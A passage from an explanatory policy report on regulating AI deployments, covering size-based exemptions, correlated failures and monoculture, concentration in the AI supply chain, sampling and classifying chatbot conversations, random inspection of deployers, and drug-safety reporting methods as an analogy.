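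The United States has tried to regulate the small sources directly. In 1973, under a court order, the EPA issued a plan requiring an 82 percent cut in petrol use in Los Angeles during the smoggiest months. The public was incredulous, and even the Sierra Club, an environmental group, admitted that the plan was unrealistic. Congress responded by postponing the deadlines for clean air. According to Adelman, most of the later improvement came from direct federal rules, including emissions standards for vehicles. These standards apply to a small number of carmakers, so the agency never had to negotiate with each driver.

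Exempting small actors is safest where a few large ones do most of the harm. Sneeringer and Key (2010), in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, note that when firm sizes are heavily skewed, a threshold can reduce the regulator's work while still covering most production. Adelman could test this for air pollution because the EPA had estimated emissions from both large and small sources. No such inventory exists for AI, so nobody knows whether exempt deployers cause 5 percent of the harm or 80 percent.

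### Livestock farms that count as pipes

American water law has tried to regulate part of a diffuse pollution problem as a concentrated one. Manure from a feedlot can reach a river by many routes, much like other farm runoff, but the Clean Water Act lists the "concentrated animal feeding operation" as a point source alongside pipes and ditches. EPA defines feeding operations as those that confine animals on ground where no crops or grass grow. An operation with 1,000 animal units (1,000 beef cattle or 2,500 hogs) counts as large and falls under the permit programme. Medium-sized operations count only under certain conditions, such as when a ditch carries their waste into a stream.

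Most of these operations have no permit. EPA's *NPDES CAFO Permitting Status Report* (2025) counted 21,279 large and medium operations at the end of 2024, of which 6,772, or 32 percent, had one. The 2024 edition put the share at 29 percent a year earlier. Kansas reported permits for all of its 429 operations, Iowa for 162 of 3,938 and Arkansas for none of 776.

The law explains some of the gap, because an operation needs a permit only if it discharges pollution into protected waters. In 2003 the EPA tried to make every large operation apply for a permit unless it could show that it had no potential to discharge. A federal appeals court struck that down in 2005, and another rejected a narrower version in 2011. Regulators therefore again need evidence of a discharge before they can require the permit that would make a farm report its discharges, a problem they don't have with pipes. The law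 also treats manure that rain washes off a properly managed field as ordinary farm runoff.

Regulators can follow every procedure and still issue permits to only a small share of farms. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of Ohio's National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System* (2026) concluded that the agency's oversight of Ohio's permits for these farms met its responsibilities under the Clean Water Act. Ohio had issued permits to 20 of its 300 operations, though a low permit rate does not prove that farms are breaking the law.

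The best evidence on water quality comes from Iowa, the centre of American hog farming. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) linked the state's records of hog farms to pollution monitors downstream to study the stricter rules that the EPA introduced for the largest farms in 2003. Ammonia downstream of large farms fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, with the biggest drops in very wet months, when spills and runoff are worst. Phosphorus and dissolved oxygen improved little or not at all. Pollution rose downstream of medium-sized farms, which were exempt. Chen and colleagues estimated that the rules had little discernible effect on Iowa's water overall, because the number of medium-sized farms had grown so much.

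The threshold probably contributed to that growth. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, compared livestock farms above and below the threshold and found signs of avoidance, mainly by new farms that started out just below it. In Iowa, the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, used aerial and satellite images to find 15,309 livestock farms, of which 3,276 clustered just below the threshold, with between 950 and 999 animal units (The New Lede, *Iowa livestock boom outpaces oversight as manure pollution grows, analysis finds*, 2026). Two such farms can stand close together and still count as separate, so neither needs a permit even though together they hold almost twice the limit.

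The state had no complete list of farms. According to News From The States, its database had about 11,000, more than 4,000 short of the survey's count. In 2017 the state had itself used satellite images to find 5,000 farms it had missed.

Even so, some of Iowa's thresholds are sensible. Farms with fewer than 300 animal units make up 20 percent of the total and produce 5 percent of the manure, according to News From The States, so regulators lose little by leaving them alone. Farms over 1,000 units make up 29 percent and produce 60 percent. The half in between produce about 35 percent, which is too much to ignore.

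Factories also crowd below thresholds. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant usually counts as a major source if its permit allows it to emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) studied about 46,000 plants and found a cluster just under the line. Their preliminary model suggests that plants that would otherwise have had limits of up to about 124 tons keep to 100 instead. A plant that cuts its hours to stay under the line may well pollute less, so this is not pure evasion. But an AI developer that trained a model just under 10^25 operations and made up the lost capability in other ways would not have reduced the model's risks.

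### Correlated failure

Exemptions also assume that small actors fail independently, which would let a regulator plan for roughly the same number of failures each week. But if those actors share something that can break, the average may stay the same while the worst weeks have far more failures.

Suppose there are n deployments, and each fails in a given week with probability p. The expected number of failures is np, whether or not the deployments have anything in common. The spread around that number depends on the correlation r between any two of them, where 0 means that one failure tells you nothing about another and 1 means that all fail together. Each deployment contributes a variance of p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further r × p(1 − p). Adding these up gives

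variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical week is from the average, is the square root of this. If the failure rate is 0.1 percent and the correlation is only 0.001, learning that one deployment has failed raises the chance that any given other deployment has failed too from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent.

| Deployments | Expected failures | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r = 0.001 |
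|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 100,000 |

With a million independent deployments, almost every week would bring between 900 and 1,100 failures. With the small correlation, there could be about 900 failures in 99 weeks out of 100 and about 11,000 in the remaining one. A regulator who watched for a year might easily see only weeks with about 900 failures.

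Correlation between failures barely matters among a thousand deployments, and a study of that size would probably miss it. But correlated failures don't average out the way independent ones do as deployments multiply, so at a hundred million deployments the standard deviation of the number of failures is still as large as the average.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation, r, and nobody has measured r for AI. It still illustrates the benefit of using different models. If the same million deployments were spread evenly over four models with unrelated faults, the standard deviation would fall from 1,000 to about 500. With a hundred such models, it would be about 105.

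### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that many large organisations use to detect attacks on their Windows computers. The updated software looked for a twenty-first piece of data when there were only twenty, and the computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start were unable to download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

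Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike could therefore also have argued that its share of computers was too small to matter. The damage was so great because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and emergency services, and it had sent the update to all of them at once. The company has since released such updates in stages.

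The provider of a hosted AI model could recover faster by restoring the old version, but a faulty update may be harder to notice than a crashed computer. If an update made a model slightly more likely to leave sesame out of a list of allergens, the cafés using it would stay open and people might not connect the cases.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Goemans and colleagues describe monoculture as a situation in which one or a few AI models become so dominant that their subtle flaws turn up everywhere. They distinguish it from cascading failure, in which one system's mistake sets off another's, as can happen when AI agents trade with each other in a financial market.

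Monoculture can result from everyone choosing sensibly. Suppose a leading model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations and an obscure one does so once in 500. Each café owner should pick the leading model, and if all of them do, the expected number of dangerous answers halves. The chance of a very bad week still goes up, but no owner has any reason to consider that risk. Kahn's rail travellers in Ithaca were in a similar position.

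Sharing an algorithm can make people worse off even in normal conditions. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own staff, who make independent mistakes, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They showed that the algorithm may be each firm's best choice whatever the other does, yet the two may hire weaker recruits overall than if both had relied on their staff. When both use the algorithm, an applicant it underrates gets no independent second assessment. The result is theoretical and holds only under certain conditions, and it does not show how often real employers meet them.

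### How concentrated the supply of AI is

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed map of who depends on whom. The researchers started with 36 companies and organisations that make large models and searched Google, month by month from November 2022, for news of their deals and partnerships. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, financed or worked with whom from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Of 50 records the researchers selected to check by hand, 45 were entirely correct and one had a wrong detail. They could not check the other four, in some cases because the source page had disappeared.

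The best-connected 10 percent of companies account for about 80 percent of all ties between companies, and for about 85 percent in both AI models and computing hardware. The map includes 1,204 companies with ties involving models, but those ties are as concentrated as if there were only about 28 companies of equal size. The equivalent number for hardware is 18. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen over time, although by the equivalent-number measure it seems to have eased a little as more firms joined.

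These numbers count announced relationships, not customers or money. Searching for 36 model makers was also bound to make those 36 look central. On the other hand, Cen and colleagues think that weighting the links by revenue would probably show more concentration. Small businesses that sign up online hardly ever make the news, so the café does not appear on the map.

Dependence can also pass through several companies. One record describes IBM renting models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and another describes ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, using OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. Counting only supply links, 852 organisations are within two steps downstream of OpenAI, 924 of Anthropic and 1,019 of Google. A business that bought software from three vendors to spread its risk might find that all three products rely on the same model.

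### Counting dependence instead of deployers

European regulators already consider how heavily banks depend on a supplier when they decide whether to designate it as critical. A similar count for AI would list models and how many deployers depend on each, instead of listing the deployers. Suppose a city has 3,000 small businesses with AI agents, all exempt from supervision, and 2,800 of them are split evenly between two models. A café whose agent loads last year's menu poses little risk, and an inspector can reasonably ignore it. But a faulty update to either model would reach 1,400 businesses at once.

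## Sampling usage and inspecting at random

A regulator that counted how many businesses depend on each model would know where a fault could do the most damage, but not how often any model goes wrong. A provider can estimate that by testing the model before release or by examining a sample of real conversations afterwards. A regulator can also inspect randomly chosen deployers.

### What a clean test can prove

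Suppose a company tests a model in n conversations and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the rate. Drug companies use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that it can make a side effect look more common than it really is, since it gives a ceiling and not an estimate.

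A company would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in 100,000 conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 3,000 conversations with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 1.2 million failures a week. The company has to restart the count whenever it changes the model.

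To get more information out of a small test, Jones and his co-authors estimated the probability that each query would produce a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a single trial, but it will probably produce some dangerous answers if thousands of people try it. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether to delay a release, but a tenfold error could mean that 120,000 people are harmed a week instead of 12,000.

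A developer also has to worry about kinds of failure it has not thought of. The mathematician I. J. Good published a statistical method for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10,000 test sessions turned up six kinds of failure that each appeared once, the chance that the next session would reveal a new kind is about six in 10,000.

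But developers don't fix the number of tests in advance. They check results as they go and stop when these look good enough, so testing is more likely to end after a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit, valid no matter when the developer stops, on the chance of a new kind of failure. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this method gave tighter limits than a simple version of Good's method corrected for repeated checking.

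Their guarantee holds only if test inputs match real use or differ from it in a known way. It limits how often new failures appear, but not how bad they are. A developer that stopped testing once that limit reached one in 10,000 could still have 120,000 sessions a week with an unfamiliar failure, again assuming one session per user.

### Why a sample can be small

After release, a provider can draw conversations at random and count the failures. The number it needs depends mainly on how common the failure is and how precise the answer has to be. For a true rate p and a margin of error e, with 95 percent confidence,

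n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

Estimating a rate of 0.1 percent to within a fifth of its value, or 0.02 percentage points, requires a sample of about 96,000 conversations. The formula for this sample size does not include the total number of conversations. A correction for finite populations lowers the answer to about 95,000 if there are ten million conversations, and leaves it at about 96,000 if there are ten billion. Similarly, a cook can judge a large pot of soup from the same size spoonful as a small one, if the soup is well stirred.

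| True rate | Conversations needed to estimate it to within a fifth |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9,500 |
| 0.1 percent | 96,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 960,000 |
| 0.001 percent | 9.6 million |

In each case the sample contains about 96 failures. Sampling therefore gets harder as failures become rarer, but not as use grows. This is an advantage over visiting every deployer, which costs more with each new café.

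Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) shows how a large sample can still be too small to measure a rare event precisely. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and reported that about 0.01 percent of American conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and that about 0.002 percent broke its election rules. If the second figure is a share of the whole sample, it represents five conversations. Sampling error alone could then put the true rate anywhere from a third of the reported rate to more than twice it. The figure is good evidence that violations are rare, but a sample this size could not reliably show whether they doubled the following month.

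A sample also describes only the period it comes from, so a provider that sampled a single week would probably miss a rare week of correlated failures. The provider has to keep sampling and check again after every update.

### How providers study conversations

No one could read 96,000 conversations every week, so providers have AI models do it. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe:

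1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations.
2. A model answers set questions about each one, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
3. The software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster that comes from too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model writes a title and short summary for each cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

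An analyst then sees the clusters and their sizes, but never the conversations. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right category, compared with the 5 percent expected from random guessing. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam, which no single conversation would have revealed.

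Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that price, analysing even the 9.6 million in the last row of the table would cost less than $5,000, so cost is not the main obstacle to measuring rare harms.

Other companies do similar work. Microsoft drew 105,000 conversations at random from a week in February 2026 to study how people use its Copilot assistant at work (*AI in the Enterprise* (2026)). OpenAI regularly publishes totals on ChatGPT use under the name Signals. The results are difficult to compare because the companies use different categories. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI matched conversations to a standard American list of work tasks. Anthropic grouped the tasks in its own way, while Microsoft and OpenAI used a broader level of the list but reported their results differently. Anthropic and OpenAI each sorted the conversations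 with their own models, and Microsoft used one from OpenAI.

These studies mostly concern what people use AI for. It is harder to measure how often something goes wrong, because a model has to judge the conversation as well as identify its topic. The 94 percent accuracy applies only to topics. Anthropic's tool, now called Anthropic Insights, tends to exaggerate problems. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, and the summaries may turn ordinary guidance on the law into "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers not to use the clusters for strong claims about how common a harm is, and to have the model sort conversations into fixed categories instead, with an option for "nothing notable".

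### OpenAI's estimates of mental distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI attempted such a measurement, estimating how many people showed signs of a serious mental health problem while using ChatGPT. It wrote detailed definitions, which outside clinicians reviewed, and looked for matching conversations in its traffic.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
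|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 0.03 percent |

If the same shares applied to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported a year later, about 840,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. The share for psychosis or mania is seven times as high among users as among messages. OpenAI published both figures, but a company that wanted to look safe could publish only the smaller one.

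The company warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. The reason is that false positives distort any search for something rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a sign of crisis, and a classifier catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 0.5 percent of ordinary conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 real cases and 4,995 false ones. Only 15 percent of the flagged conversations would be real, and a rate based on the raw count would be nearly six times too high.

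A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate)/(detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives exactly 0.1 percent. But if the researcher believed the false alarm rate was 0.55 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the estimate would be 0.044 percent, less than half the true rate. Sampling ten times as many conversations would not help, because the error comes from the wrong false alarm rate.

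People could find the false alarm rate by reading some of the flagged conversations, but these are among the most private that users have. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting psychological risks from the chatbot's replies alone, suggests validating classifiers on artificial conversations and outside datasets instead. It notes that a classifier calibrated on such data may not be calibrated for real traffic. Experts also disagree with each other. Clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies in these situations were desirable agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time.

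A change in a rate over time is easier to measure than the rate itself. OpenAI estimated that an update to its model had cut the share of undesirable replies by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the type of conversation. If the classifier makes the same mistakes on the old model's replies as on the new one's, the comparison can be sound even if both rates are wrong. But OpenAI itself wrote the definitions, trained the model to satisfy them and measured the result.

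### What happens after the conversation

A provider sees what a person types but not what the person does next. If a father gets bad advice about his child's fever, the log does not show whether he followed it, ignored it or rang a doctor. OpenAI's estimates cover people who show signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. Many of them would have been ill without it, and it may have helped some. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* similarly warns that when its own method detects a risk factor, this is not evidence that any particular user came to harm.

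Sampling single conversations is also a poor way to find the gradual harm that Li and colleagues describe, because researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Anthropic's privacy rules deliberately make this difficult. Each study draws a new random sample, which stops outsiders from combining studies to identify someone, and the company says it would have to reconsider its protections if it ever allowed research that followed users.

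Data on outcomes has to come from elsewhere, such as hospital records or reports from users and doctors, but these sources don't show total usage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examined how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts in American users who seek support. It found no public source with complete data on the number of such conversations, so nobody outside the companies could turn a count of reported cases into a rate.

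### Outside access to usage data

Researchers have had few ways to check what the companies publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel helps to lead the AI Observatory, which has collected 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people who agreed to share them. That is enough to study common uses and compare models, but far too few to study rare harms. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would probably not appear, and people who volunteer their conversations may leave out the worst ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, had proposed in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that companies make such donations easier and publish transparency reports.

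Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only clusters and totals. Anthropic could check their reports for privacy breaches, confidential information, factual errors and content that could help with misuse, but it could not block a finding for being unflattering. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed the AI consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

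The pilot also showed how hard it is to study conversations that nobody is allowed to read. A badly worded question puts conversations in the wrong category, and the researcher can't catch the error by looking at examples. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected the wording was at fault.

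This is outside research, but it is not an audit. Anthropic chose the partners, drew the samples, ran the software and removed or edited up to 5 percent of the material, mostly to avoid publicising ways around its safeguards. It also found the process slow and expensive. An auditor would at least need to confirm that the sample was random and test the classifier on conversations the auditor chose.

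### Privacy limits

Clio's protections limit, but do not eliminate, what an analyst can learn about any one person. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool and recovered private medical details from artificial conversations in up to 65 percent of cases. In an audit Anthropic had commissioned, a team from Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues do not think this result rules out their attack, while Anthropic regards attacks of the same general type as possible but too difficult to be worthwhile.

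*CanaryBench* (2026), which tests whether summaries of conversations leak private details, raises a different problem. People who fear that their questions could appear in a published analysis, even an anonymous one, may stop asking about their health. The paper suggests using differential privacy for published counts, which adds a little random noise so that no one can tell whether a given person's data is included. This noise could make a count of five unreliable, though it would barely affect a count of 100,000.

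Minimum cluster sizes have the same effect. If a tool discarded every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, a sample of 250,000 would lose anything that happened less than once in 5,000 conversations, so an analyst would be least likely to see the rarest unexpected harms. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after the Imperial team linked one cluster to a well-known open-source project. A larger sample would compensate and would be cheap at 2024 prices.

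Business customers often refuse to let the provider keep any data. Banks and hospitals have good reasons for this, but the provider then has nothing to sample, and it may not notice if someone steals a customer's password and misuses the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes storing the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, while still checking for misuse. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases starting in the autumn.

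These exclusions matter for the café because its agent reaches the model through an interface for businesses, and the Clio study and the 2026 pilot both left out customers who use such interfaces. The Copilot study covers businesses, but not schools or data that Microsoft must keep within the EU. A provider could run the same analysis on its business traffic if its contracts allowed, but for now published samples mostly consist of people's direct chats with an assistant.

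### Inspecting deployers at random

A sample of conversations can show that one allergen answer in 5,000 is wrong without showing which cafés are careless. To find those, someone has to inspect individual cafés. Nobody can inspect them all, so the question is whether a small chance of inspection is enough to make the rest be careful.

In the simplest model, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, a business breaks a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose. If the gain is g, the chance of inspection is q and the fine is F, inspection deters when

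qF > g

Suppose a regulator inspects 500 of a million deployers at random each year, and each deployer could save $1,000 a year by skipping a required check. The chance of inspection is one in 2,000, so the fine would have to exceed $2 million for skipping the check to be unprofitable on average. If inspectors missed half of the violations at the deployers they inspected, the fine would have to exceed $4 million.

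No café could pay that. A fine deters a business only up to the amount it can lose, and the law may set a lower limit. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaking most of its rules, but for small firms the maximum is the lower of the two. A business with sales of €400,000 a year could therefore be fined at most €12,000. Deterring it from a gain of €1,000 would take a one in 12 chance of inspection, or more than 83,000 inspections a year among a million such businesses. At 440 visits a year each, this would require about 190 inspectors.

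The EU's AI Act requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the Act within its territory, and to give it adequate money and staff. The Act sets no minimum number of inspectors or inspections. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and the duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so there is no record of routine inspections yet to show whether the authorities have enough staff.

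Businesses often behave better than the formula predicts. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington noted that American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. He showed that a regulator can get more from a small budget by inspecting known offenders much more often than everyone else, because a firm that is caught then faces more inspections as well as a fine. This works for factories that expect an inspection every year or two, but a café that expects one every 2,000 years has little reason to care whether it is listed as an offender.

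Tax collection offers better evidence on small, scattered actors. In an experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority to audit a random selection of taxpayers from a group of more than 40,000. Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer or bank had already reported, and substantial on income that people reported themselves. Letters threatening an audit made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by employers or banks. A low risk of audit therefore matters much less when a third party has the same information. For a café's agent, the provider that hosts the model could be that third party, though its records would show what the agent told customers, not what was in the food.

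Random inspection is much better at measuring how many deployers break a rule than at stopping them. If 500 random visits find 50 violations, the true share is probably between 7 and 13 percent, whether there are 100,000 deployers or a million. The American tax authority audits a small random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to learn which kinds of return deserve closer attention. A regulator that sent all its inspectors to businesses with complaints against them would catch more offenders per visit but would not learn how many others there were.

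Inspectors could also save time by testing public-facing agents from a desk. EU market surveillance authorities can obtain products under a cover identity and may use this power remotely for AI systems. The café's agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, but a food safety inspector could still pose as a customer and ask which dishes contain sesame. At 50 such conversations a day, one inspector could check 11,000 businesses a year, and eight could check more than the 83,000 needed in the example above. This would catch a café that had loaded last year's menu, since the agent would give the wrong answer every time. Because of the rule of three, it would almost never catch an agent that made one dangerous mistake in 10,000 answers.

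### Models on users' own machines

None of this sampling covers a model that someone has downloaded and runs at home, because no provider is involved to keep logs. Ansari treats such use as a limit on monitoring by commercial providers, and notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training does. To get equivalent data from home computers, a government would have to put software on them, which few people would accept and the most dangerous users would remove.

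Some substitutes exist. Anyone can download the model, so a regulator can run the 300,000 trials itself without the maker's permission. But it would have to guess what people ask, and it could test only the original version, not the thousands of modified copies. Volunteers could donate their conversations. A random survey of 2,000 households could estimate how many people run a model at home. If 2 percent of them did, the estimated range would be about 1.4 to 2.6 percent. But the survey would find only about 40 such households, far too few to detect a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

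## Reports of harm and the search for patterns in them

Provider logs and inspections don't show what happens to the customer who eats the sesame. The doctor who treats that customer sees the harm, and drug regulators have relied on such doctors for decades. Anyone who suspects that a medicine has hurt someone can report it, and the regulator searches the reports for medicines and illnesses that appear together more often than expected. Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because the regulator waits for reports instead of looking for cases.

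### From a doctor's suspicion to a withdrawn drug

Suppose a woman develops jaundice three weeks after starting a new painkiller. In the United States, she or her doctor can report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though neither has to. The manufacturer must tell the FDA within 15 days if it learns of a serious reaction that the drug's label does not mention. The report describes an adverse event, which is any harm that follows use of a product, so nobody needs to show that the painkiller caused the jaundice.

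Someone then has to make the report comparable with others. According to the FDA, the report follows an international format and each event gets a term from a standard medical dictionary, so that one doctor's "icterus" and another's "jaundice" count as the same event. Until 2026 the reports went into seven databases, which took in about 6 million a year and cost about $37 million a year to run, or roughly $6 a report. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched a single replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

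Software screens the pooled reports for unusual combinations. Medical reviewers read the reports behind each one and consider whether the timing fits, what else the patients were taking and whether they recovered after stopping the drug. They call a pattern a signal if it suggests that a drug may cause harm and deserves further study. Researchers can check a signal against health records by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not. If the evidence supports the suspicion, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who may take the drug or press the manufacturer to withdraw it.

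Case reports have often been enough to get a drug withdrawn. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the best evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. The best evidence was case reports for 330 of the 462 products and a randomised trial for only 27. Regulators have since come to expect stronger evidence. Case reports were the main evidence against 85 percent of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, but only 35 percent of those launched from 2000 to 2008.

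The median gap between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose harms were reported quickly were not withdrawn any sooner after the report. Countries also disagreed, and 179 of the products were withdrawn in only one country. Since the study covers only withdrawn drugs, it can't show how many harmful ones stayed on sale, or how many useful ones regulators removed by mistake.

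### The proportional reporting ratio

No one can look for patterns in 6 million reports by reading them. One of the simplest screening methods is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of one product's reports that name a particular event with the share of other products' reports that name it. If the new painkiller has 1,000 reports and 30 of them name jaundice, the ratio is 3% divided by the percentage of other products' reports that name jaundice.

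| | Reports naming jaundice | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The painkiller | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Jaundice makes up 3 percent of the painkiller's reports and 1 percent of the rest, so

ratio = (30/1,000)/(1,000/100,000) = 0.03/0.01 = 3

The calculation uses no denominator, meaning the number of people who took the drug, which regulators often don't know. Under-reporting also cancels out if it affects all of a drug's events equally. If the painkiller really caused or coincided with A cases of jaundice and B other events, and doctors report a share s of each, then

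sA/(sA + sB) = A/(A + B)

and the share of reports naming jaundice is the same however small s is.

For the same reason, the ratio does not measure how often the harm happens. The painkiller's ratio would be 3 whether 10,000 people had taken it or 10 million, though the second group's risk could be a thousand times lower. A ratio of 3 also does not mean that the drug triples anyone's risk, because each event's share of the drug's reports depends on how many reports there are of other events. If the painkiller also gave people headaches and 1,000 more reports arrived about those, jaundice would fall to 30 reports in 2,000 and the ratio to 1.5, though the drug would be just as harmful to the liver.

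Publicity distorts the ratio in the other direction. Suppose a newspaper links the painkiller to jaundice, and doctors send in 60 cases they would not otherwise have reported. The painkiller now has 90 jaundice reports out of 1,060, and the ratio rises to 8.5 even though the drug's effects have not changed.

Small numbers can also produce false signals. Three jaundice reports where a regulator would expect one also give a ratio of 3, but chance alone produces three or more about 8 percent of the time, so a regulator that screens thousands of drug-reaction pairs will see many flukes. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues in Britain proposed flagging a pair only if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a result that chance would rarely produce. They tried this on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 flags. About 70 percent were already known reactions, 13 percent probably came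 from the disease being treated, and 17 percent needed further investigation. That is a good yield for a simple calculation, provided someone has time to review all the flags.

### Reports that never arrive

Most harms are never reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and counted how many had also been reported. The median share that went unreported was 94 percent. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings. In five of the general practice studies, the median unreported share was 80 percent for serious reactions and 95 percent for all reactions, but in hospitals it was 95 percent even for more serious reactions. Studies that looked for one serious reaction to one drug had a median of 85 percent.

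If 94 percent of cases went unreported, 100 reports would represent about 1,700 cases. But the unreported share ranged from 82 to 98 percent in the middle half of the studies, so the regulator's 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 600 to 5,000 cases.

Later researchers have mostly studied why doctors don't report. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies. The most common reasons were not knowing what or how to report, which came up in 86 percent of the studies, and lack of time or interest, which came up in 85 percent. Fear of a lawsuit came up in 29 percent of the studies. On average, 38 percent of the people surveyed said they didn't know what or how to report. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires, and none of the studies described the people who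 did not answer. Training raises reporting, but the effect fades, and García-Abeijon and colleagues saw little change since their previous review in 2009.

### A vaccine that surveillance caught, and a painkiller that it missed

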